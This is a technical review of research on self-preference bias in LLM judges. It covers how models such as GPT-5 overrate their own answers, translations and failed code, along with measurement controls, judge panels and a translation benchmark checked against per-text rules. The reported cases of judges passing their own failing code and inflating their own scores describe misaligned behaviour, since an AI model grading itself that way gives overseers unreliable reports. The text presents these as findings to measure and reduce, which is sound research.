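Prometheus learned from GPT-4's verdicts, so it may overrate text that GPT-4 wrote. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Mitral 7B on 2,000 of the answer pairs used for Prometheus 2, once with GPT-4's verdicts and once with GPT-3.5's. On ordinary chat answers, the judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts agreed better with people, at 73.4% compared with 68.1%. But when GPT-4 had written a deliberately bad answer and another model a better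 one, it chose correctly only 25.3% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the other judge. Both did worse than chance because the bad answers were designed to mislead, so GPT-4's influence accounts for only a small part of the failure.

All of these experiments on trained judges and students used chat answers, so applying their results to judges of translation is an inference. If it holds, Prometheus and InstructScore would somewhat overrate translations by GPT-4 or by systems trained on its output. M-Prometheus, which Pombal and colleagues trained on Claude's translation examples, might overrate Claude's translations instead.

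One reason to expect a modest effect is that the teacher wrote both the good and the bad training texts for all three judges, so the judges could not have learned that one author is better than another. They could still have learned the teacher's preferences, since the top grade went to whatever GPT-4 or Claude treated as excellent.

A bias toward one model's writing also cannot explain why Prometheus and InstructScore scored their own selections so highly. Tower generated both the candidates and the greedy baseline, so a bias toward Tower's text would have raised all the scores equally. If the judges had picked the candidates that read most like GPT-4, each should have scored the other's selections much higher than the greedy output, but the increases were small. The risk is greater when M-Prometheus compares Claude with a rival system, because a bias toward Claude's style would raise only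 Claude's scores.

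## Telling self-preference from deserved praise and from poor judgement

Suppose an LLM gives its own translation 88 points out of 100 and a rival's 82, while people give the LLM's translation only 80. The LLM may favour its own writing, but its translation may also be better than the rival's, which would explain why it scored higher. The LLM may be lenient with all translations, which would explain why its score is higher than people's. Or it may know the language too poorly to score reliably. The rank-based measure that Xu and colleagues used for translation rules out leniency, but not deserved praise or poor judgement.

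Most research on separating these explanations uses chat answers, code or exam questions. Two of the studies below include translation, both from German to English.

### Comparison with gold judgments

To allow for deserved praise, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge with a neutral standard. The judge chose between its own answer and a rival's, in both orders. Three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judged the same pairs, and their majority verdicts served as gold judgments. The bias score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate:

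$$\text{bias score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Here δ is the true difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is a function that turns a difference into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. If the answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the judge's chance of choosing its own from 50% to 62%. If its own answer is far better, with δ = 3, the same bias raises the chance only from 95% to 97%. A biased judge can therefore get a low score when the answers differ greatly in quality.

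Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Qwen's gold win rate was 54.5%, so by that standard it slightly underrated its own answers. Without the gold standard, the difference between the two judges could look like self-preference by Qwen.

The gold judgments are only a rough standard. On 100 chat questions, they matched human annotators' judgments 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. For translation, Chen and colleagues used 500 German sentences from WMT's 2019 competition. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B judged its own translations against those of Qwen2.5 7B, its bias score was 2.5 points.

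This method rules out deserved praise to the extent that the gold judgments are right, and it rules out leniency because the judge compares two answers. But poor judgement can still produce a high bias score. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time and it picks between answers at random. It will choose its own answer half the time and get a bias score of 45 points without favouring either answer. The smallest judge in the study, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, but the 0.5B model may have been guessing.

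### Separating leniency from favouritism

A judge that scores answers one at a time can be lenient, so the measure has to allow for that. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this with a regression, a formula fitted to thousands of scores at once:

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

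S is the average human rating of the answer, δⱼ is the judge's general leniency, and βⱼ is how closely its scores follow the human ratings. [own] is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the self-preference. Similarly, [family] is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, such as an older Claude model when Claude is the judge, and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for each criterion and random error.

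In the paper's example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and the constants are zero. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge scores the rival's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

The data consisted of 5,364 answers and summaries by nine models, each rated by three trained annotators on up to six criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But that is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, so it could change which of them ranks first.

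The estimate depends on the human ratings. If the raters miss real differences in quality, some deserved praise will look like bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from models in other families, so errors in the human ratings are less likely to explain the whole effect.

The regression also has no term for how hard a question is for the judge. Suppose a model overrates every wrong answer to questions it cannot solve. All of its wrong answers are to such questions, but many of its rivals' wrong answers are to questions it can solve, and it recognizes those as wrong. The regression would then show self-preference even if the model treats all authors alike.

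### Counting undeserved passes

Some tasks have a right answer that can be checked without human ratings. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used two such tasks in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with unit tests, which are small checks that code either passes or fails. The judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.

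The measure starts from the criteria that an answer objectively fails. The overestimation rate of judge J for model G is the share of these failures that J marks as passes:

$$O(J, G) = \frac{\text{G's failures that J marks as passes}}{\text{all of G's failures}}$$

The overestimation ratio divides the judge's rate for itself by its average rate for the models in S, which come from other families:

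$$R(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G \in S} O(J, G)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Good answers cannot raise it, because only failures count, and equal leniency to everyone cancels out.

GPT-5's code failed 337 tests. As a judge, GPT-5 marked 128 of these failures as passes, a rate of 0.380. Its average rate for unrelated models was 0.0188, so its ratio was about 20. These are the results for the largest model of each family and for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model:

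| Judge | Own failed code tests passed | Others' failed code tests passed | Ratio, code | Ratio, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 |

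So self-preference can persist even when the criteria are objective, but it varies greatly. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges in the full study had ratios above 1, though only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failures.

The ratio of 20 makes the effect on a benchmark look larger than it is. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, at 97%, and its ratio is so high partly because it made so few mistakes about other models. Its rate for itself was 36 percentage points higher than its rate for others. The gap was 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio is only 1.34. The 128 undeserved passes amount to 2.3% of the 5,685 tests.

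Part of the ratio may also arise because a strong programmer's bugs are subtle, so any judge would miss more of GPT-5's. Pombal and colleagues checked this by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures about 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the other model. Subtle bugs therefore do not seem to explain the whole preference, though the margins of error are wide and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle.

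The researchers also tested subjective criteria with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using a majority vote of five judges as the standard. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9 too many, while Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias for or against itself.

Self-preference also depends on the format of the judgement. On IFEval, it was clearly worst when the judge had to choose the better of two answers, and about equally weaker when the judge checked criteria or gave an overall score. This comparison covered only open models, but it suggests that self-preference may be a problem for translation systems that use pairwise tournaments, especially when the judge's own translations are among the candidates.

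None of these tasks is translation. A programmer can test code by running it, but no program can establish whether a translation is right. The ratio of 20 is evidence that a very accurate judge can miss its own mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how much GPT-5 would overrate its own German translations.

### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to replace the single judge with a panel. Pombal and colleagues took the largest judge from each of the five families and let the majority decide. They then calculated how often the panel passed each member's failures, compared with those of unrelated models:

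| Member | Ratio as sole judge, code | Panel's ratio for its code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel lowered the ratio for four of the five members, but it still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, a change that could be due to chance.

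GPT-5's own vote cannot explain the remaining ratio of 4.18. A failure needs at least three votes to pass, so at least two other judges must have made the same mistake. This suggests that GPT-5's bugs were harder to spot. If difficulty alone accounts for a ratio of about 4, GPT-5's own ratio is still roughly five times as high as difficulty would explain.

A panel of judges, like an ensemble of metrics used to select translations, cancels only the errors that its members don't share. Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of such panels, cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, even outside their own family.

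### The sceptical case

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most measured self-preference is poor judgement. The questions a model answers wrongly are usually ones it finds hard, so it is also likely to judge other answers to them badly. If it then votes for its own wrong answer, it may just be guessing.

Their control is a substitution. They take the cases where the judge's answer is worse than a rival's and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to that rival, and measure again:

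$$\Delta = s(\text{own},\ \text{rival}) - s(\text{substitute},\ \text{rival})$$

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer. Guessing affects both terms equally, so only a preference for the judge's own answer should remain.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to data and methods from four earlier studies, including the translations of Chen and colleagues. All values are percentages, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

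| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | German to English | 42.4 | 39.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | German to English | 31.0 | 27.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | German to English | 23.3 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
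| GPT-4 | news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

When judging translations, Llama 3.1 8B voted for the worse one 42.4% of the time if it had written that translation itself, and 39.3% of the time if another model had. Self-preference therefore accounts for only 3.1 points, much less than the first figure alone suggests. After this correction, all three translation judges still showed a small but statistically significant preference for their own work.

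On average, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to poor judgement, but the results vary widely. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, where the judge favoured its own answer less than the substitute. Counting these as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. Roughly half the experiments still showed a significant preference after the control, and Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its original preference on MMLU.

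The control also changes which judges look biased. In these results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, each judge compared its own chat answers with Llama 3.1 70B's:

| Judge | Bias score against gold judgments | Preference left after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.6 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge had by far the highest bias score, but it voted about half the time for its own losing answers and about half the time for the substitutes, as random voting would. The larger judges were more accurate but still preferred their own losing answers. Their scores against the gold judgments were low because that measure covers all the questions, so the votes they failed to give their good answers offset the undeserved votes they gave their bad ones.

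A judge might also repeat a mistake it made when answering. If it misreads a question the same way again, any answer based on that misreading will look right to it, whoever wrote it. In the mathematics, code and exam tests, Roytburg and colleagues therefore tried using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B still favoured their own versions by about 13 and 12 points on average, which is good evidence of a real preference, at least in these two models.

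The control has a weakness when used for translation. Three LLMs decided which version was worse, but two translations can both be worse than a third even when one of them is much better than the other. In that case, a judge that prefers its own version to the substitute may be right.

### Languages a judge knows poorly

The sceptical argument matters most for languages with little training data. A plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses machine translation into a poorly covered language as its example of a task where guesswork looks like self-preference.

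Suppose a model translates badly into Bemba and can barely read it. Its translations should lose nearly every comparison, but when it is the judge, it picks them half the time because it is guessing. Using another company's model as the judge would remove any self-preference, but the verdicts would be no better if that model were also guessing, so the first step is to find a judge that knows the language.

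Rank-based measures have the same problem. If two peers place a model last of three and the model ranks all three at random, it will give itself an average rank of 2 instead of 3 and appear biased. Random ranking cannot explain Claude's result in the study by Xu and colleagues, however, because Claude ranked its own translations well above the others. Claude may instead have misread the same sentences both when translating and when judging. Replacing its translations with others that contain the same misreadings would test this.

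Another way to rule out guesswork is to test the judge first. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of chat answers that clearly differed in quality, and treated any model that chose the better answer less than 80% of the time as unfit to judge. They then paired each model's answers with others of nearly equal quality, as scored by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

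LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs. Its baseline, the rate at which it chose a given answer when neither was its own, was 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two was swapped, so its neutral result isn't evidence that it judged fairly.

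### Recognition or familiarity

Two explanations compete for the preference that remains. One is that the judge recognises its own text and rewards it. The other is that it likes text it finds predictable, and its own text happens to be predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here pᵢ is the probability the judge gives to the i-th of the text's n tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the judge was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, a judge would overrate another model's text just as much whenever that text was equally predictable.

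Pombal and colleagues tested both ideas with nine open models. They asked each judge whether it had written a given answer, and calculated the overestimation ratio separately for the answers it claimed and those it did not. They also calculated the ratio for only the most predictable quarter of all answers, so that a judge's own text competed with text it found similarly familiar:

| Judge's own answers | Code | IFEval | HealthBench |
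|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed as its own | 1.88 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Not claimed | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Most predictable quarter | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

On code, the preference appeared only when the judge recognised its own work, and it persisted among equally predictable answers. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but a judge may instead be more willing to claim a program because it thinks the program is correct. On the other two tasks, most of the ratios are too close to 1 to decide between the explanations.

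Telling a judge who wrote something can bias its score, even when the information is false. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so style could not reveal the author. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the author's identity is therefore sensible, but a judge can still recognise a style.

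Changing the style of the answers can reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the chat answers of two models in the same lively style, and the bias score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This fits both explanations, because rewriting removes traces of the author and also makes the text less predictable to the model that wrote it. Rewriting would be risky for translation, because it could correct errors the judge is supposed to find or add new ones.

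Recognition is unlikely to explain every case of self-preference. In Li and colleagues' preference leakage experiments, judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output, although they could not reliably identify those models' answers. A preference for writing that resembles their own is enough to produce that result, and it would affect a judge of translations even if the judge did not know who wrote them.

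## Checking translations against rules written for each text

A judge that gives an overall score has to determine what matters in a translation, so its stylistic preferences can affect the score. A narrower question, such as whether one phrase has the right meaning, leaves less room for those preferences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples, covering 109 languages, that strong translation systems get wrong. The contributor of each example wrote rules that name the specific mistakes to look for, and an LLM checks translations against those rules. Most examples are short texts of about 19 words, and the rest use images, audio or video.

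### From a mistake to a rule

In one example, most systems translated the Italian "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. The rule requires "formaggio" to stay in Italian, as it does in the human translation. In a Korean example, a stallholder calls an elderly customer "halmeoni", which literally means "grandma" but is a customary way to address an older woman. Most systems wrote "Grandma". The rule allows "ma'am" or no form of address, but nothing that implies the two are related.

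The rule checker is an LLM whose prompt contains one rule, the source and the translation being checked, but not the human translation. It outputs only "pass" or "fail". Examples have 1.9 rules on average, and a translation has to pass all of them. A system's score is the percentage of examples it passes.

To submit an example, a contributor writes a text, a correct translation and the rules. Up to ten systems then translate the text. The example qualifies only if the human translation passes the rules and no more than two machine translations do. A reviewer then decides whether the systems' mistake matters and the rule is fair. Contributors made an average of ten attempts for each valid example.

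### Why a rule can help a judge

Rules may help because a model that misses a difficulty when translating will probably miss it again when judging. In an invented example, a Czech newspaper reports that the "sestry" have gone on strike for higher pay. The word "sestra" means both "sister" and "nurse", and a model writes that the sisters have gone on strike. When the same model judges this translation, it may miss the error and give the fluent sentence a high score. A rule stating that "sestry" means nurses here supplies the missing information, so the judge only has to check whether the translation mentions nurses.

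This argument doesn't apply to every mistake, because it can be easier to recognise a bad translation than to produce a good one. "How do you say cheese in English?" sounds odd even to someone who hasn't seen the Italian, so a judge could catch a mistake the translator missed.

Judges missed most of the mistakes or treated them as minor. Zouhar and colleagues also tested generic judges, which are LLMs prompted to rate a translation from 0 to 100 without any rules. On average, LLM translations passed only 7.2% of the examples, but the generic judges gave them 68.5 points. The judges' prompt describes translations in that range as "good" and needing only light proofreading.

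Evidence from outside translation is similar. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of three judges on seven benchmarks. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of judge mattered less than what the judge was shown.

A judge may still disregard the information it receives. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges of question answering often failed to follow a reference answer that contradicted what they had learned in training. Rule checkers could ignore a rule in the same way, and they also make ordinary mistakes. Each human translation had to pass its rules before the example could qualify, so nearly all of them should pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 99.9% of them, but GPT-5.4 Mini passed 91.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite 90.0%.

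### How people ranked the same translations

The main results cover 29 systems on 911 text-only examples. For a smaller test, 22 people fluent in both languages rated translations of 317 examples by six of the systems, along with the human translations. They used contrastive ESA, with the competing translations side by side, and rated everything twice, at first without the rules and then with them. In this table, Gemma 4 is both the rule checker and the generic judge:

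| Translation | Rules passed (%) | Generic judge | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1 | 78.3 | 60.3 | 94.0 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 83.3 | 64.6 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7 | 83.1 | 66.5 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2 | 80.0 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0 | 84.8 | 66.5 | 70.9 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
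| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7 | 77.3 | 67.0 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

People rated the human translations highest even before they saw the rules. Judging without the rules, Gemma 4 scored four of the six systems above the human translations and gave its own output the highest score of all. GPT-5.4 Mini rated the human translations below 23 of the 29 systems in the full test, including Google Translate. But when GPT-5.4 Mini checked translations against the rules, it passed 91.3% of the human translations and 3.7% of Google's.

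Seeing the rules also changed people's ratings. The order of the seven stayed the same, but the human translations' lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. The annotators may have overlooked some mistakes until they read the rules, or they may have deferred to the contributor's opinion about what mattered.

Zouhar and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, multiplied here by 100:

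| Average agreement | Rule checkers | Generic judges | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With others of the same kind | 86.9 | 71.3 | 35.1 |
| With people | 90.5 | 34.9 | 16.2 |

Agreement with people was measured on only 21 pairs, formed from seven sets of translations. All six rule checkers reversed people's ranking of the same pair, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, so each scored 100 × (20 − 1)/21, or 90.5. The generic judges' scores ranged from −14 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

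The human translations also have a large influence on these figures. They pass the rules by design, and the metrics that use a reference compare them with themselves. Recalculating tau from the published scores, without the human translations and with the two kinds of metric separated, gives a different picture:

| Evaluators | All seven | Six systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checkers | 90 | 87 |
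| Metrics with a reference (MetricX, COMET-22, chrF) | 80 | 72 |
| Generic judges | 35 | 60 |
| Metrics without a reference (MetricX, CometKiwi) | −80 | −71 |

Rule checkers still come first, but the low average of 16.2 for metrics covers two very different groups. Metrics that use a reference translation ranked the six systems at least as well as the generic judges did, while metrics without one nearly reversed the human ranking. With only 15 pairs of systems, small differences between the groups mean little.

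This partly supports treating a fall in COMET-22 scores as evidence of worse translations. A reference contains some of the same information as a rule. For example, the human translation leaves "formaggio" in Italian and calls the Korean customer "ma'am". The LLM judges had neither the rule nor the reference, so the comparison doesn't show that COMET-22 would beat an LLM judge that had the reference.

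### Self-preference when checking rules

Rule checking also reduced self-preference in five of the six models. Zouhar and colleagues used a rank-based measure like that of Xu and colleagues, expressed as a share of the ranking's length, with positive values for models that favour themselves:

| Model | As generic judge | As rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 20.2% | 6.9% |
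| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.3% | −8.9% |

A figure of 28.2% means Gemma ranked its own translations more than a quarter of the list higher than the other models ranked them.

The pass-or-fail format may explain some of the reduction in self-preference. Most systems fail most examples, so many translations tie, and a judge has fewer chances to rank its own translations higher. Some self-preference remained, as it did when Pombal and colleagues tested judges with criteria that a program can verify. As a rule checker, GPT-5.4 Mini gave itself a pass rate of 10.2%, higher than the rates it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, TranslateGemma, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.7 Flash. The other five checkers ranked all four above GPT-5.4 Mini.

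Gemini 3.1 Pro's negative figure is weak evidence that it scores its own translations strictly. As a generic judge, it gave them an average of 95.4, its highest for any translator, and gave the human translations 90.8. No other generic judge ranked Gemini first. Human raters also rated it the best of the six systems they assessed, but did not rate it above the human translators.

### Showing the rules to the translators

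If translators fail because they overlook a difficulty, they should do much better when someone points it out. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by including the rules in the translation prompt. In another version, the model wrote its own rules before translating. All the scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better, even for MetricX:

| Score | No rules | Rules by the model | Rules by people |
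|---|---|---|---|
| Examples passed (%) | 7.2 | 12.9 | 89.8 |
| Generic judges | 68.5 | 69.5 | 86.0 |
| MetricX, with reference | 78.1 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| COMET-22 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 80.7 |
| chrF | 50.0 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| MetricX, without reference | 81.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| CometKiwi | 66.0 | 65.0 | 61.4 |

The published table swaps the labels of COMET-22 and CometKiwi. In the main results, most systems score about 66 on CometKiwi and about 70 on COMET-22, so the metric that fell from 66.0 to 61.4 must be CometKiwi.

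The rise to 89.8% shows that the models could usually produce an acceptable translation when given the rules. It does not by itself show that the translations improved in other ways, because the checker applied those same rules. The increases in COMET-22, chrF and MetricX with a reference are better evidence of improvement. These scores are not fully independent of the rules, because the same person wrote the rules and the reference, and some rules name the exact word to use.

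Metrics that use a reference do detect the improvement, although Zouhar and colleagues conclude that translation metrics cannot. Scores from both metrics without a reference fell, probably because these metrics give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source's wording, even when a literal version is wrong. The full results fit this explanation, since CometKiwi scored the human translations lowest and those from Lara and Google Translate highest, though these two systems passed less than 6% of the examples whichever checker was used. Using CometKiwi to select translations of such texts could therefore favour literal mistakes.

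The generic judges' scores rose by 17.5 points, so these judges can detect some of the improvement. They gave the human translations an average of about 77 points, compared with 86.0 for translations by models that had seen the rules. Both kinds of translation usually avoided the mistakes in question, so the judges may give higher scores to the way models write.

Rules written by the model helped little, and Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extra reasoning. A model that can write a useful rule about "sestry" hardly needs it, because it must already interpret the word as "nurses" in that text and predict that a translator might get it wrong.

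The same gap exists in other tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had judges compare 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about chat, code, science and other subjects. The pairs were difficult because the worse answer often looked better, for example by being longer or better formatted. Judges that wrote their own criteria chose correctly about 58% of the time, and human-written criteria raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models wrote better criteria when they could consult human-written ones for similar questions, but still did worse than human authors.

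### Ordinary texts and the cost of rules

The benchmark consists of texts on which models fail, so its results are weak evidence of how well generic judges assess ordinary translations. Contributors looked for mistakes that LLMs make, and the judges are also LLMs, including some that made those mistakes. On WMT's 2026 texts, Gemini 3.6 Flash had no text-specific rules and still ranked whole systems much as people did.

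Using the same rubric for every text added almost nothing there. *Hy-MT3* introduces TransRubric, a judge that checks each translation for standard types of error, such as omissions and wrong terminology. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it averaged 0.832 over the system and instance levels, compared with 0.830 for Gemini without the rubric. A general instruction to look for mistranslations doesn't include facts about the particular text, such as that "sestry" are nurses.

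Selecting examples that systems failed also lowers the pass rates of the systems that contributors tested, much as selecting translations by a score raises that score. This cannot explain all the low pass rates, because 19 of the 29 systems never appeared on the contributors' platform. The best of those 19, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 15% to 23% of the examples, depending on the checker.

A pass means only that a translation avoided the mistakes named in the rules, so the translation may still contain other errors or read badly. The wording of a rule can also affect the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of medical and research questions, judges' verdicts could be predicted better than chance from the text of the criterion alone. This is partly because some criteria are harder to meet, but vague wording may also contribute.

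Someone must write these rules for each new text before a system can use them to select translations. The model calls for each accepted example cost about 12 cents, so most of the expense is human time. According to *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), the same problem limits example-specific criteria in health care, law and research, because each new example requires more work from experts.

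Reusing rules for other target languages could save some of that work. In one Hindi example, a speaker calls the gap between two options a "nineteen-twenty difference", meaning it is negligible. Llama 4 Maverick translated this as a difference of "19-20 thousand". The idiom is just as difficult to translate into Czech, so the rule needed little change. Zouhar and colleagues had an LLM adapt 100 examples to five new target languages. Of the adapted versions, 48% passed the automatic checks, and reviewers accepted 64.1% of those, so about three in ten were usable. The most common reason for rejection was that the rule no longer made sense in the new language.
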